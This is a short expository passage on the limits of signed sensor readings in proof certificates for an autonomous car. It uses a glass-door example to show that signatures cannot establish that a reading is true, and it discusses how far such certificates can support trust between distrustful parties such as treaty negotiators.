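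Signing each reading stops an attacker with access to the car's data bus from replacing "34 m" with "43 m". The attacker could still record a signed reading of 43 m and send it again later, so the sensor has to include the time or a running number in each message before signing it.

A signature cannot show that a reading is true, because the sensor signs the reading only after taking it. Suppose the obstacle is a glass door 37 m away, but the laser passes through it and measures a wall at 43 m, so the sensor signs "43 m". Every signature on the certificate is valid and every step of the proof is correct, but if the car accelerates for the full 0.18 seconds, it hits the door at about 3.8 m/s.

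The laboratory's signature under the error bound also does not make the bound correct. It shows who vouches for ±3 m, which is useful after an accident and gives the laboratory a reason to be careful. A radar that detects the glass could provide evidence about the obstacle itself because it adds a second measurement, whether or not that measurement is signed.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will help parties who distrust each other, such as states negotiating a treaty, because checking a certificate requires "minimal trust among said parties". Each side can check the proof on its own computer, but if one side owns the sensors and their keys, the other would have to trust the readings unless it regularly inspected those sensors or installed its own.
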